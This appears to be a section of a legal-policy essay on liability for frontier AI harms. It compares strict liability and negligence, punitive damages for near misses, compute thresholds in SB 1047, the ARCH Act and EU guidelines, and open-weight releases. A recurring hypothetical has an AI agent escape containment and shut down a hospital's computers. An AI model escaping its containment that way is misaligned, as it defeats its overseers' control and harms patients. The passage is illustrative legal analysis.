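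For the largest harms, waiting may mean victims are never compensated. Weil understands that liability insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use, though courts tend to award less. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages cannot deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for, and recommend regulation to fill the gap.

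Weil's solution is to have juries add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse. The added damages would reflect the larger risk. In his example, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with a world population of eight billion, to 8,000. At $10 million per death, the total is $81 billion, which he would spread over the cases in which victims can sue.

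Weil would make punitive damages available without the malice or recklessness they currently require. This would make strict liability more like a threshold duty, because the developer would pay for a risk as well as for a harm. The court would still have an actual failure to examine, which is better evidence of danger than the number of operations used in training. But because punitive damages imply condemnation and a reporting duty does not, a careful developer ordered to pay them would have a much stronger complaint about unfairly assigned culpability than one that had to submit a safety report because its training run was large.

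Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a new risk and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, even though society depends heavily on these companies to discover such risks. He concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. Weil is more skeptical of relying on rules because he doubts that the government knows which precautions to require, and he wants any new regulation to leave tort claims intact. His objection applies less to a duty to evaluate a model and report the results than to a detailed safety code, because the developer would still decide how to make the model safe.

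## Why liability without fault can be fair, and the case against it

Suppose a developer spends $200 million isolating, testing and monitoring a new model. An agent running on the model escapes anyway, through a flaw that no reasonable engineer would have found, and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient misses urgent treatment and loses a leg. Under negligence law the patient bears the loss because the developer took reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the developer pays. Either way, someone who did nothing wrong bears the loss, so a defender of strict liability has to explain why it should be the developer.

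### Unequal risks

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, compared the risks that two parties impose on each other. An airplane can crash into a house, but the homeowner poses no similar danger to the pilot. Fletcher called such a risk nonreciprocal and thought it explained why the pilot must pay for damage on the ground even if he flew carefully. Two pilots sharing airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who sues after a collision has to show that the other was negligent.

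Fletcher's underlying principle, modeled on John Rawls's theory of justice, is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. A person injured by an extra risk can claim compensation, but she can't necessarily have the activity stopped or its operator punished, because society may need the activity.

The patient exposed the developer to no comparable risk, so on Fletcher's view she has a right to recover damages. But he treated whether this defendant should have to pay as a separate question, and he allowed excuses, such as unavoidable ignorance, even under strict liability. Some courts, for example, have excused the owner of a vicious dog who had no reason to know that it was dangerous.

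The excuse that nobody knew about the flaw would probably fail in this case. A developer that builds a containment system and assesses the risk of escape knows what kind of accident to expect, just as a blaster knows that rocks will fly even though he cannot predict where each one will land. The excuse would be stronger if the model did a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. But allowing it would, like negligence law, give developers a reason not to look too closely at their models' dangers.

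In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. In the hospital case they lead to the same result, since the patient could have done nothing about the developer's agent and gained nothing from its use.

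### Burdens and benefits

In 1963, a drunken sailor named Lane returned to his Coast Guard ship in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For no apparent reason, he turned wheels on the drydock wall that opened valves and flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), Judge Henry Friendly made the government pay the drydock's owner. He doubted that holding the government liable would prevent accidents, since the owner was better placed to fit locks to the valves. But he reasoned that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities, and that damage by drunken sailors is a characteristic risk of running ships.

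Keating (1997) argues in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that the people who benefit from a risky activity should also bear the cost of the injuries it regularly causes. Even when imposing the risk is reasonable, he considers it unreasonable to keep the benefits and leave the victim with the loss.

The theory depends on whether the enterprise can spread the cost. Keating contrasts a man who accidentally hits a bystander while separating two fighting dogs with a company that bottles soda. Making the man pay only moves a heavy loss from one unlucky person to another. The company makes so many bottles that some are sure to burst, so it can estimate the damage in advance and include the cost in the price.

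A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users resembles the bottling company. Its developer could estimate how many injuries the chatbot will cause in a year and include their cost in the price, and having been careful would not justify leaving that cost out. Keating's argument is strongest for frequent, modest injuries like these. It is weakest for the disasters that compute thresholds address, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to price them, and a single disaster might cost more than all the customers could pay.

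Under Keating's theory, the relevant size is that of the business. A laboratory could use 10^26 operations on a model it never sells and have no customers to share losses with. Revenue is a better guide than compute to whether a developer can spread losses, so California's $500 million revenue tier fits the theory better than its compute threshold does.

### Acting and causing

Honoré (1999), in *Responsibility and Fault*, placed less weight on the kind of risk or the kind of business. He argued that intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. He compared acting to placing a bet, since people take credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, and so should accept responsibility when they turn out badly. By this reasoning, a developer that would have taken credit if its model had discovered a drug can hardly deny responsibility for the lost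 leg.

This gives the developer a responsibility without settling what it owes. Honoré treated blame and legal liability as important but secondary questions. In *Strict Liability in Private Law*, Gardner similarly thinks that people who act blamelessly can still face unwelcome moral consequences, such as an obligation to justify or excuse what they did. The developer might owe the patient an explanation and some help. Requiring it to pay full compensation needs a further reason, which Fletcher or Keating could supply.

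Richard Epstein's *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) bases liability on causing harm, without requiring fault. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, grouped it with his own article as an attempt to defend tort liability without relying on economics or utilitarianism. Epstein discussed a Minnesota case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), in which a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a storm and the ship did $500 worth of damage to the dock. Leaving would have been foolhardy, but the court still made the shipowner pay. Epstein reasoned that if one company had owned both the ship and the dock, it would have decided which to risk and borne the loss itself. He saw no reason why the shipowner should escape the loss because the dock belonged to someone else.

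The same test applies to the developer. If it had owned the hospital and been responsible for the patient's care, it would have had to weigh the value of running the agent against the damage it might do. Its $200 million of precautions would have reduced the chance of damage, but it would still have had to pay for any that occurred. This is the simplest of the four theories and the hardest on careful developers. It also makes compute irrelevant, since a developer owes the same compensation when a small model causes the same injury.

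### Whether liability needs a wrong

Ernest Weinrib rejected this approach in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995). He argued that a tort suit connects two people as the doer and the sufferer of the same injustice, so any reason for liability has to apply to both of them at once. A developer's ability to spread losses makes it a convenient source of money, but doesn't explain why an injured patient has a claim against it. A public fund could spread the loss even further. Weinrib also thought that liability without a wrong treats the parties unequally, because it protects the plaintiff from the effects of the defendant's actions but gives no weight to the defendant's freedom to act.

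Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, discusses a related objection by Alan Brudner. Every action carries some risk of injuring somebody, so if strict liability means that nobody has a right to act in ways that happen to injure others, it is hard to see how anyone has a right to act at all.

Keating has a good answer to Brudner, which is that the developer keeps its right to run the model but has no right to leave the patient with the cost of an accident. His answer to Weinrib is less complete. He says that enterprise liability depends on what the enterprise has done, which explains why this developer pays and not some other rich company. But the developer's ability to spread the cost still has nothing to do with the patient. This objection applies less to Fletcher's theory, which compares only the risks the two parties impose on each other.

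John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky take a position between these camps in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability* (2016). They point out that many torts are wrongs even when the person who commits them is not to blame. Someone who walks onto a neighbor's land after an honest mistake about the boundary still trespasses, and a clumsy driver can be negligent while doing his best. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities is different because someone who uses explosives carefully violates no duty but is still liable for the harm they cause. They accept this liability as a narrow exception in a body of law that otherwise concerns wrongs.

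A court that held a developer strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity would not be criticizing the developer's conduct, but calling the model a defective product would imply that the developer should not have sold it, even if its engineers were blameless.

### The careful developer's complaint

Developers who take precautions can object that strict liability treats them like wrongdoers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel went further and called strict liability irrational as a moral position. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, replies that blame and the duty to repair harm are separate questions. On this view, negligence holds people responsible only for their culpable actions, while strict liability holds them responsible for their actions, culpable or not, and neither holds them responsible for pure chance. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility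 For Outcomes*, also defends a form of responsibility for outcomes that need not justify blame or punishment.

Negligence law doesn't match payment to blame very well either. Keating retells Jeremy Waldron's story of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shop window. Nothing happens to Fortune. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who sues him for $5 million, enough to bankrupt him. The two were equally careless, and they owe different amounts because of luck.

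Strict liability requires developers to compensate victims without condemning the developers' conduct, which weakens the objection that it brands careful developers as guilty. Careful developers even have a reason to prefer it. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that lawsuits can deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money, and a plaintiff who need not prove fault has less reason to search a company's files for embarrassing evidence. But a careful developer also loses the chance to have a jury clear it of fault.

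A more practical complaint is that a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same amount for the same injury. Over many accidents, this unfairness mostly disappears because the careful developer has fewer of them. If each accident costs $10 million and the careful developer has one a year while its rival has ten, they pay $10 million and $100 million a year. When accidents are very rare, however, a careful company may have the only one in a decade and go bankrupt, while its careless rival is lucky and pays nothing.

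It is also hard to tell which developers are careful. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer might use the best available safeguards and still release a model that could help someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to wait until safeguards improve. He thinks negligence law would miss this because, after a car crash, for example, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed to make the trip.

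Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could say the same about releasing a model. If he is right, a developer that releases an unreasonably dangerous model has been negligent, however much it spent on testing. The choice between negligence and liability without fault then matters mainly when the release was justified but someone was injured anyway, which is when the careful developer's complaint is most sympathetic.

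### When many people run capable models

Fletcher's theory looks the most promising for compute thresholds, because a very large training run might identify the companies that impose unusual risks. But he compared the risks that two parties impose on each other, and a threshold measures only one party. A hospital patient poses no danger to a developer, whether it trained its model with 10^26 operations or 10^25. If each company's agent can shut down her hospital, both companies impose a nonreciprocal risk on her.

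A threshold would pick out the right companies only if models above it were much more dangerous than the ones other people were running. That may be roughly true when a few developers are far ahead, but it becomes less true as more companies reach the same capabilities. Fletcher noted that *Rylands*, the case of the flooded mine, would have been decided differently in textile country, where many mills had their own reservoirs. If every large company ran agents that could break into the others' systems, the companies would put each other at risk, like pilots sharing the same airspace. On his theory, a company harmed by another should then have to prove negligence. Strict liability would only replace each company's risk of suffering a loss with the risk of having to pay for another's.

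This doesn't release developers from liability to everyone. A person who runs no agents is still exposed to a risk they don't impose in return, like the homeowner under the flight path, no matter how many companies run agents. And even if most households eventually run agents, an unreleased model that is far more capable than theirs could still expose them to an unusual risk. Fletcher's theory would therefore support a threshold that moves with the frontier better than a fixed one, because a company that crosses 10^26 operations in 2030 may add little to the risks people already impose on one another.

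The spread of capable models is less of a problem for Keating's theory. He thinks matching burdens to benefits can justify strict liability even for reciprocal risks, as long as the enterprise can spread the cost. The spread of models is also less of a problem for Slavny's two considerations. A developer can usually do more than a hospital to prevent an escape, whether or not the hospital runs agents too.

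### Benefits that developers cannot capture

Ramakrishnan gives a different reason for rejecting strict liability: a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. He largely sets aside the question of fairness between the parties, saying that tort doctrine and ordinary morality are both deeply divided on it.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. To use invented figures, suppose that each answer is worth an average of $1 to society, of which the developer earns 5 cents, and that occasional overdoses cost an average of 10 cents per answer. Under strict liability, the developer loses 5 cents on every answer, so it trains the model to refuse, and society loses a net benefit of 90 cents each time. Under negligence, the developer can answer without paying for overdoses, because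 giving the information is reasonable. Ramakrishnan expects similar effects on medical diagnosis, and thinks strict liability might push developers away from consumers and toward business customers, who are less likely to sue over self-harm.

An old reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. An English judge said so in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a steam engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan answers that markets do not work that neatly, and that liability has probably driven valuable vaccines off the market.

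The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, has a better reply, which is that the government should subsidize activities that benefit outsiders and keep strict liability for the harm they cause. Weil agrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and he thinks excusing developers from paying for accidents is a poorly targeted way to add to them.

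Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change a developer's decision about whether its model should answer or refuse. In the medicine example, a developer with a $1 billion grant would still lose 5 cents on each answer, and it would keep the grant if its model refused. To change that decision, the government would have to pay the developer more than 5 cents for each useful answer of that kind, and do the same for countless other kinds. No agency is likely to manage that, and Ramakrishnan doubts a legislature would try.

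He seems right about the medicine, and his argument creates a problem for Keating. If most of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing, matching burdens to benefits would mean the public should share the cost. A government fund for AI injuries could do that. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such a fund but regards it as a radical reform that a legislature should consider alongside wider economic changes.

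The argument is much weaker in the hospital case. The escape benefited nobody, so making developers pay for escapes would not lead them to withhold anything useful, except perhaps some experiments. Software that finds security flaws is a harder case. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many attackers have such tools, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers, yet strict liability would be based only on the harm. These examples favor limiting strict liability to particular kinds of accident rather than applying it to everything a large developer's models do.

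### Harms too large to pay for

All of these theories assume that the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which it can't. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programs for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the expected totals in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
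|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would recover at most 2.5% of their losses.

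Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a better incentive because the developer can avoid liability by taking enough care, but his figures only partly support this. If courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it, paying $50 million to avoid an expected total of $60 million under the basic program. If courts required the $200 million comprehensive program, the developer would do better to stay with the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Neither liability rule is enough to secure precautions that expensive, so a government that wanted them would have to require them before any harm occurred.

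The punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses would close this gap only if near misses were common enough. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Using the earlier figures of $10 billion for the largest insurable loss and $10 million per death, the limit would be $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would fall to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

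He also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to cover itself. But Ramakrishnan points out that general-purpose models are hard to insure because people can misuse or modify them in so many ways. California's highest court gave a similar reason in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) when it refused to hold makers of sound components liable for other companies' dangerous products.

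An insurance requirement would also revive the complaint that developers bear burdens before there is evidence that their models are dangerous. A careful developer with a harmless model could lose the right to release it because no insurer knew how to price the risk. That would be a far heavier burden than a safety report, but the developer could at least try to persuade an insurer that its model was safe, which a compute threshold doesn't allow.

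## Responsibility for harm done by users and modified models

A criminal unknown to the developer may use its AI model to shut down a power station. Critics of California's SB 1047 thought it unfair to hold the developer responsible for such a crime. None of the enacted threshold laws makes developers pay for this kind of harm, but the ARCH Act would, and ordinary tort law may already do so in some cases. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that tort liability can always apply unless a law rules it out.

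### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng argued in TIME in 2024 that SB 1047 made the mistake of regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. He compared the technology to a motor, which could go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Because the motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, he argued, liability would put it "in an impossible situation". His earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, defines a technology as a tool with many possible uses and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. On this view, a company that sells a diagnostic product to hospitals should be liable if the product misdiagnoses patients, but the developer of the underlying model should not.

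AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling critical harm. It did not require them to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, which Ng is right to say no developer could do. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm done by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do.

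The comparison with a motor also overlooks that developers have some influence over what users do with their models. A developer can train a model, though imperfectly, to explain chemistry but refuse to help with nerve gas, whereas nobody can make a motor that runs in a blender but not in a bomb.

Ng's distinction also depends on having an application builder between the developer and the harm. A terrorist who asks a public chatbot for help is using an application, and the model's developer usually built it. If he instead downloads a model and runs it himself, he is the only application builder, and he probably couldn't compensate his victims.

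The main reply to Ng is that a developer can be responsible for its own carelessness without being responsible for the user's crime. If Owen hands his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk, and the friend runs someone over, Owen has done something wrong even though he wasn't driving. Ramakrishnan thinks it is legally and morally indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for foreseeably enabling misuse. He leaves open how far their liability should extend, a question American courts have long disagreed about in other industries.

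### Harm through another person's act

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused the injury. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning roughly that the injury resulted from the kind of risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, identifies two powerful defenses for cases where a third person's crime comes between the breach and the injury. The defendant can argue that it had no duty to protect the victim from someone else, or that the crime was a superseding cause, which breaks the legal connection between the defendant's carelessness and the injury.

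The Restatement (Third) of Torts weakens both defenses. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, an intervening act prevents liability only if the harm falls outside the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a badly made car stalls on a railroad crossing and the train's driver deliberately rams it, killing the person inside. The carmaker isn't liable for the death because nobody would have predicted the driver's act. Whether the act was a crime makes no difference under section 34, and the carmaker would also escape liability if a sinkhole had swallowed the car.

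Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that courts do not recognize a general tort of "negligent enabling", and that the Restatement's approach could make a fertilizer manufacturer liable to the victims of a terrorist's bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed such a suit in 1999. Courts have also refused to hold phone makers liable for distracted drivers, or banks liable for lending money to people with bad driving records. *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* argues instead that courts have long recognized enabling torts and have become more willing to impose liability for them.

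Courts have limited these claims in cases about car and gun sales. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive dangerously, but courts have found no duty to check whether buyers have valid licenses, according to a Restatement comment quoted by Ramakrishnan. These are no-duty rulings, in which a judge dismisses a whole category of claims without asking a jury whether the particular dealer was careless. New York's highest court rejected negligent marketing claims against gun makers in 2001, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a similar suit, framed as a public nuisance claim, in 2004. Congress restricted such suits further in 2005.

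Negligent entrustment is an established exception. Someone who possesses a dangerous item, in these cases almost always a car or a gun, must not let a person he knows to be incompetent use it. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that this duty depends on the owner's continuing power to permit or forbid the item's use. Most states that have considered the question therefore hold that selling or giving away a car outright is not entrustment, whatever the seller knows about the buyer.

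If courts followed this reasoning for AI, entrustment could cover a developer that runs its model on its own servers but not one that publishes the weights. If the first developer's staff learned that a customer was planning an attack and left his account open, they would be acting much like Owen. But most customers give no such warning, and New York's court has said that defendants generally have no duty to control other people even when they could.

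Foreseeability should be the easiest element to prove in a case about catastrophic misuse. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including whether the models made weapons easier to develop, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. Victims would find it harder to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty and to prove that its breach made a difference.

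Suppose a developer negligently releases a model without testing it for hacking ability, and someone uses it to attack a water utility. The victims have to show that testing would have led the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, and that the attack would then have failed. Weil considers the difficulty of proving this a reason for strict liability, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

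Goldberg and Zipursky confine their argument to tort suits and take no position on whether governments should regulate conduct that enables crime. A state can license drivers even though a car dealer need not check their licenses. Similarly, a legislature can require large developers to test for misuse without contradicting the cases in which courts found no duty.

### The novice hacker and the careless university

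Ramakrishnan tests liability rules on a model that teaches programming exceptionally well. A novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer owes the wallet's owner compensation because the theft would not have happened without the model. Ramakrishnan finds this highly implausible, and most people would probably agree, since people don't expect a programming teacher to repay what a former student steals.

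Under negligence law, the developer is liable only if it acted unreasonably. Teaching programming is useful and usually harmless, so a judge would probably dismiss the claim. The result could change if the novice had told the model that he meant to rob a particular person's wallet, and the developer had neglected an inexpensive monitoring system that would have stopped the lessons. The claim would then be based on the lack of monitoring rather than the teaching itself.

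In another of his cases, a university obtains a copy of a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it (trains the finished model further on additional data) to diagnose rare diseases. The model then misdiagnoses a patient. The table compares the two liability rules in these cases and in a third, about theft.

| Case | General strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| A model teaches a novice to program, and he robs a crypto wallet | Developer pays | Developer probably pays nothing unless it ignored clear signs of the plan |
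| A university carelessly fine-tunes a medical model, and a patient is misdiagnosed | Developer pays, even though the mistake was the university's | University pays; developer pays only if it had reason to expect carelessness |
| An employee steals a model that the developer guarded badly and uses it to kill people | Developer pays | Developer probably pays, because it failed to guard a dangerous thing |

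Negligence law doesn't always excuse a developer when somebody else commits the crime. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. A court could treat a model that can design pathogens the same way. The duty would depend on what the model can do and how easily someone could steal it, and knowing the number of operations used to train it would add little to a court's understanding of either.

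Ramakrishnan's first two cases are effective objections to general strict liability, but hardly anyone proposes a rule that broad. Weil would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and teaching programming isn't one. The theft of a wallet also falls far short of the ARCH Act's definition of catastrophic harm.

The university case is a more serious problem for the ARCH Act. Suppose the university's careless fine-tuning contributes to 100 deaths. The Future of Life Institute's text exempts accredited universities from liability under the act, although patients could still sue the university for negligence. If the original developer meets the act's compute test, it is strictly liable. The act lets the developer seek contributions only from other responsible developers, and voids any contract under which the university would reimburse it.

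The reason given in the act's findings is that large developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to business customers, who have limited ability to test or safeguard the models. That is a good reason to protect a small company that builds a product on a model it cannot inspect, but a poor reason to protect a university that has its own copy of the weights and has modified them badly. In the university's case, a careful developer would be held liable for someone else's carelessness.

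### Three rules for modified models

Lawmakers and regulators have tried to decide how far a model's original developer should remain responsible after someone else changes it. The three rules below use compute in different ways and assign different kinds of responsibility.

SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Under AGORA's text of the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the bill's duties of care. Below that threshold, the original developer's duties extended to the modified copies, which the bill called derivatives.

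Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, although removing a model's safeguards usually costs less than that. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so $10 million would buy roughly 10^25. The July 2024 version that Foley & Lardner describe had no minimum cost, so a later amendment probably created the gap by mistake. The original developer would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications.

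Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, though this threshold is only indicative. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the company must notify the Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later training remains part of the same model's life cycle. The Commission's guidelines state that they do not apply to liability law.

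The ARCH Act makes all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect full compensation from any of them. The chain includes the original developer and any frontier developer that substantially fine-tuned the model or released its weights. It excludes contributors so remote that no reasonable jury could find them a proximate cause. A developer that releases weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of them within five years.

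Suppose Company A trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million, and publishes the weights. Company B, which has never trained a large model, fine-tunes a copy. Three years after the release, a criminal uses B's version to kill 100 people, a kind of harm that A could have foreseen. The European cutoff is a third of A's training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how the result changes with the amount of fine-tuning, using Foley & Lardner's approximate price.

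| B's fine-tuning | SB 1047: who owes the duty of care for B's version? | EU guidelines: who is a provider? | ARCH Act: who is strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations ($1 million), 0.5% of the original | A, if the gap in the definition was a mistake | A | A |
| 4 × 10^25 ($40 million), 20% | B | A | A |
| 8 × 10^25 ($80 million), 40% | B | A for the original, B for its modification | A |
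| 1.2 × 10^26 ($120 million), 60% | B | A for the original, B for its modification | A and B |

With 4 × 10^25 operations, B would have been the developer under the Californian bill but isn't a provider under the European guidelines. Under the ARCH Act, B owes nothing until one of its own training runs exceeds 10^26 operations, even if it removed the model's safeguards on purpose. Its victims could still sue it for negligence, but the act would lead most of them to sue A instead, which is probably richer.

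When both companies are liable under the ARCH Act, A may pay much more than its share. Suppose the damages are $2 billion and B is 70% responsible but has only $100 million. A's share is $600 million, but it pays $1.9 billion to cover what B can't. If A paid only its share, the victims would be left $1.3 billion short, so either A or the victims must bear a loss out of proportion to their fault.

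Under the European guidelines, B could also acquire a provider's duties because A kept its training compute secret. If B doesn't know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the cutoff with a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which B's 4 × 10^25 operations would exceed.

The European Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk, so the company that makes the modification should assess it. This is the best defense of using compute here. Most modifications are much smaller, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

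Foreseeability is also why A should have to plan for someone removing its safeguards with little compute. People in the industry know this happens to open-weight models, so A can test for it before release. But the company that removes the safeguards is more to blame than A for what follows, even though it used little compute. The one-third rule is a sensible way to decide who should test a changed model, but it would be a bad way to decide who is culpable for a crime, which may be why the Commission kept it out of liability law.

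### Control over later use

The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't indicate whether its developer can stop people from misusing it. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One offers its model through a website, and the other publishes the weights. Both then learn that criminals are using their models to attack hospitals. The first developer can close the criminals' accounts and add a filter the same day. The second can only warn the hospitals, because it can't recall the copies.

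Developers can also release models in ways that are neither fully open nor fully closed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification that policymakers inherited from open-source software. A developer can, for example, give trusted researchers the weights and offer everyone else a restricted service. It can also let operators of critical infrastructure use a new model to find and repair their own security flaws before the public gets access. These choices affect how much harm a user can do, and a developer can make them for a model of any scale.

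A model's scale is some evidence of what its developer could have foreseen. But as Ramakrishnan points out, general-purpose models can be misused in so many ways that they are hard to insure, and this also makes any particular misuse harder to anticipate. A developer can reasonably expect a large training run to lead to some kind of harm, which is a stronger argument for a duty to test than for holding the developer liable for every crime that testing might have missed.

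Open-weight release is the hardest case because the developer has to take all its precautions before it knows who will use the model. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine how the model works and smaller companies compete with the largest ones, benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. Ng warned in TIME that compliance costs would discourage open releases and make AI less competitive and less safe.

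These benefits don't excuse carelessness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares an exemption for open models to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that protected charities from tort claims. A charity should check that the food it gives away isn't spoiled, however generous the gift. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability law probably does not cover a developer that publishes weights without a commercial motive, but negligence law does unless a court makes an exception.

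A developer could also argue that its release made no difference because criminals already had equally good models. This argument is strong for the tenth developer to publish a model with a given ability but weak for the first, and a fixed compute threshold does not account for the order of release.

The EU normally exempts providers of open-source models from several documentation duties, partly because publishing the weights and other details already makes a model transparent. Providers lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a reasonable use of scale, a crude measure of risk, because the burden of documentation is far smaller than the harm from a mistaken release that nobody can reverse, and the provider can still contest the classification.

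The ARCH Act's five-year rule is harder to defend. It makes a developer that tested thoroughly before publishing its weights liable for strangers' later modifications, which it cannot prevent. The time limit offers some relief, but the act does not specify whether a victim could still sue in the sixth year under its general strict liability clause. If the victim could not, strict liability would end after five years for an open-weight developer but not for one that kept its model on its own servers, where it could still stop misuse.

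## Duties that other laws tie to size

Chemical plants, banks, websites and ordinary employers all take on legal duties when they pass a numerical threshold, usually without anyone alleging that they have done harm. Compute thresholds therefore have many precedents. But the quantity of chlorine at a plant, a bank's assets and a website's user count are evidence of different things, and a law based on one of them supports a compute threshold only if training compute is evidence of something similar.

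### Tonnes of chlorine

In 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU's directive on industrial accidents, now in its third version (Seveso III, 2012), lists dangerous substances and sets two quantities for each. Two American agencies each set only one per substance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers on the site, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public outside it. The table gives the EU and American quantities for chlorine, a poisonous gas that many waterworks use as a disinfectant, and the number of standard American 2,000-pound containers needed to reach each quantity.

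| Rule | Chlorine threshold | Containers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety standard | 1,500 pounds (0.7 tonnes) | 1 | Analyze hazards, train workers, maintain equipment |
| EPA risk management rule | 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) | 2 | Model a worst-case release, run a prevention program |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | 12 | Notify the authorities, adopt an accident prevention policy |
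| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | 28 | Also submit a safety report and prepare an emergency plan |

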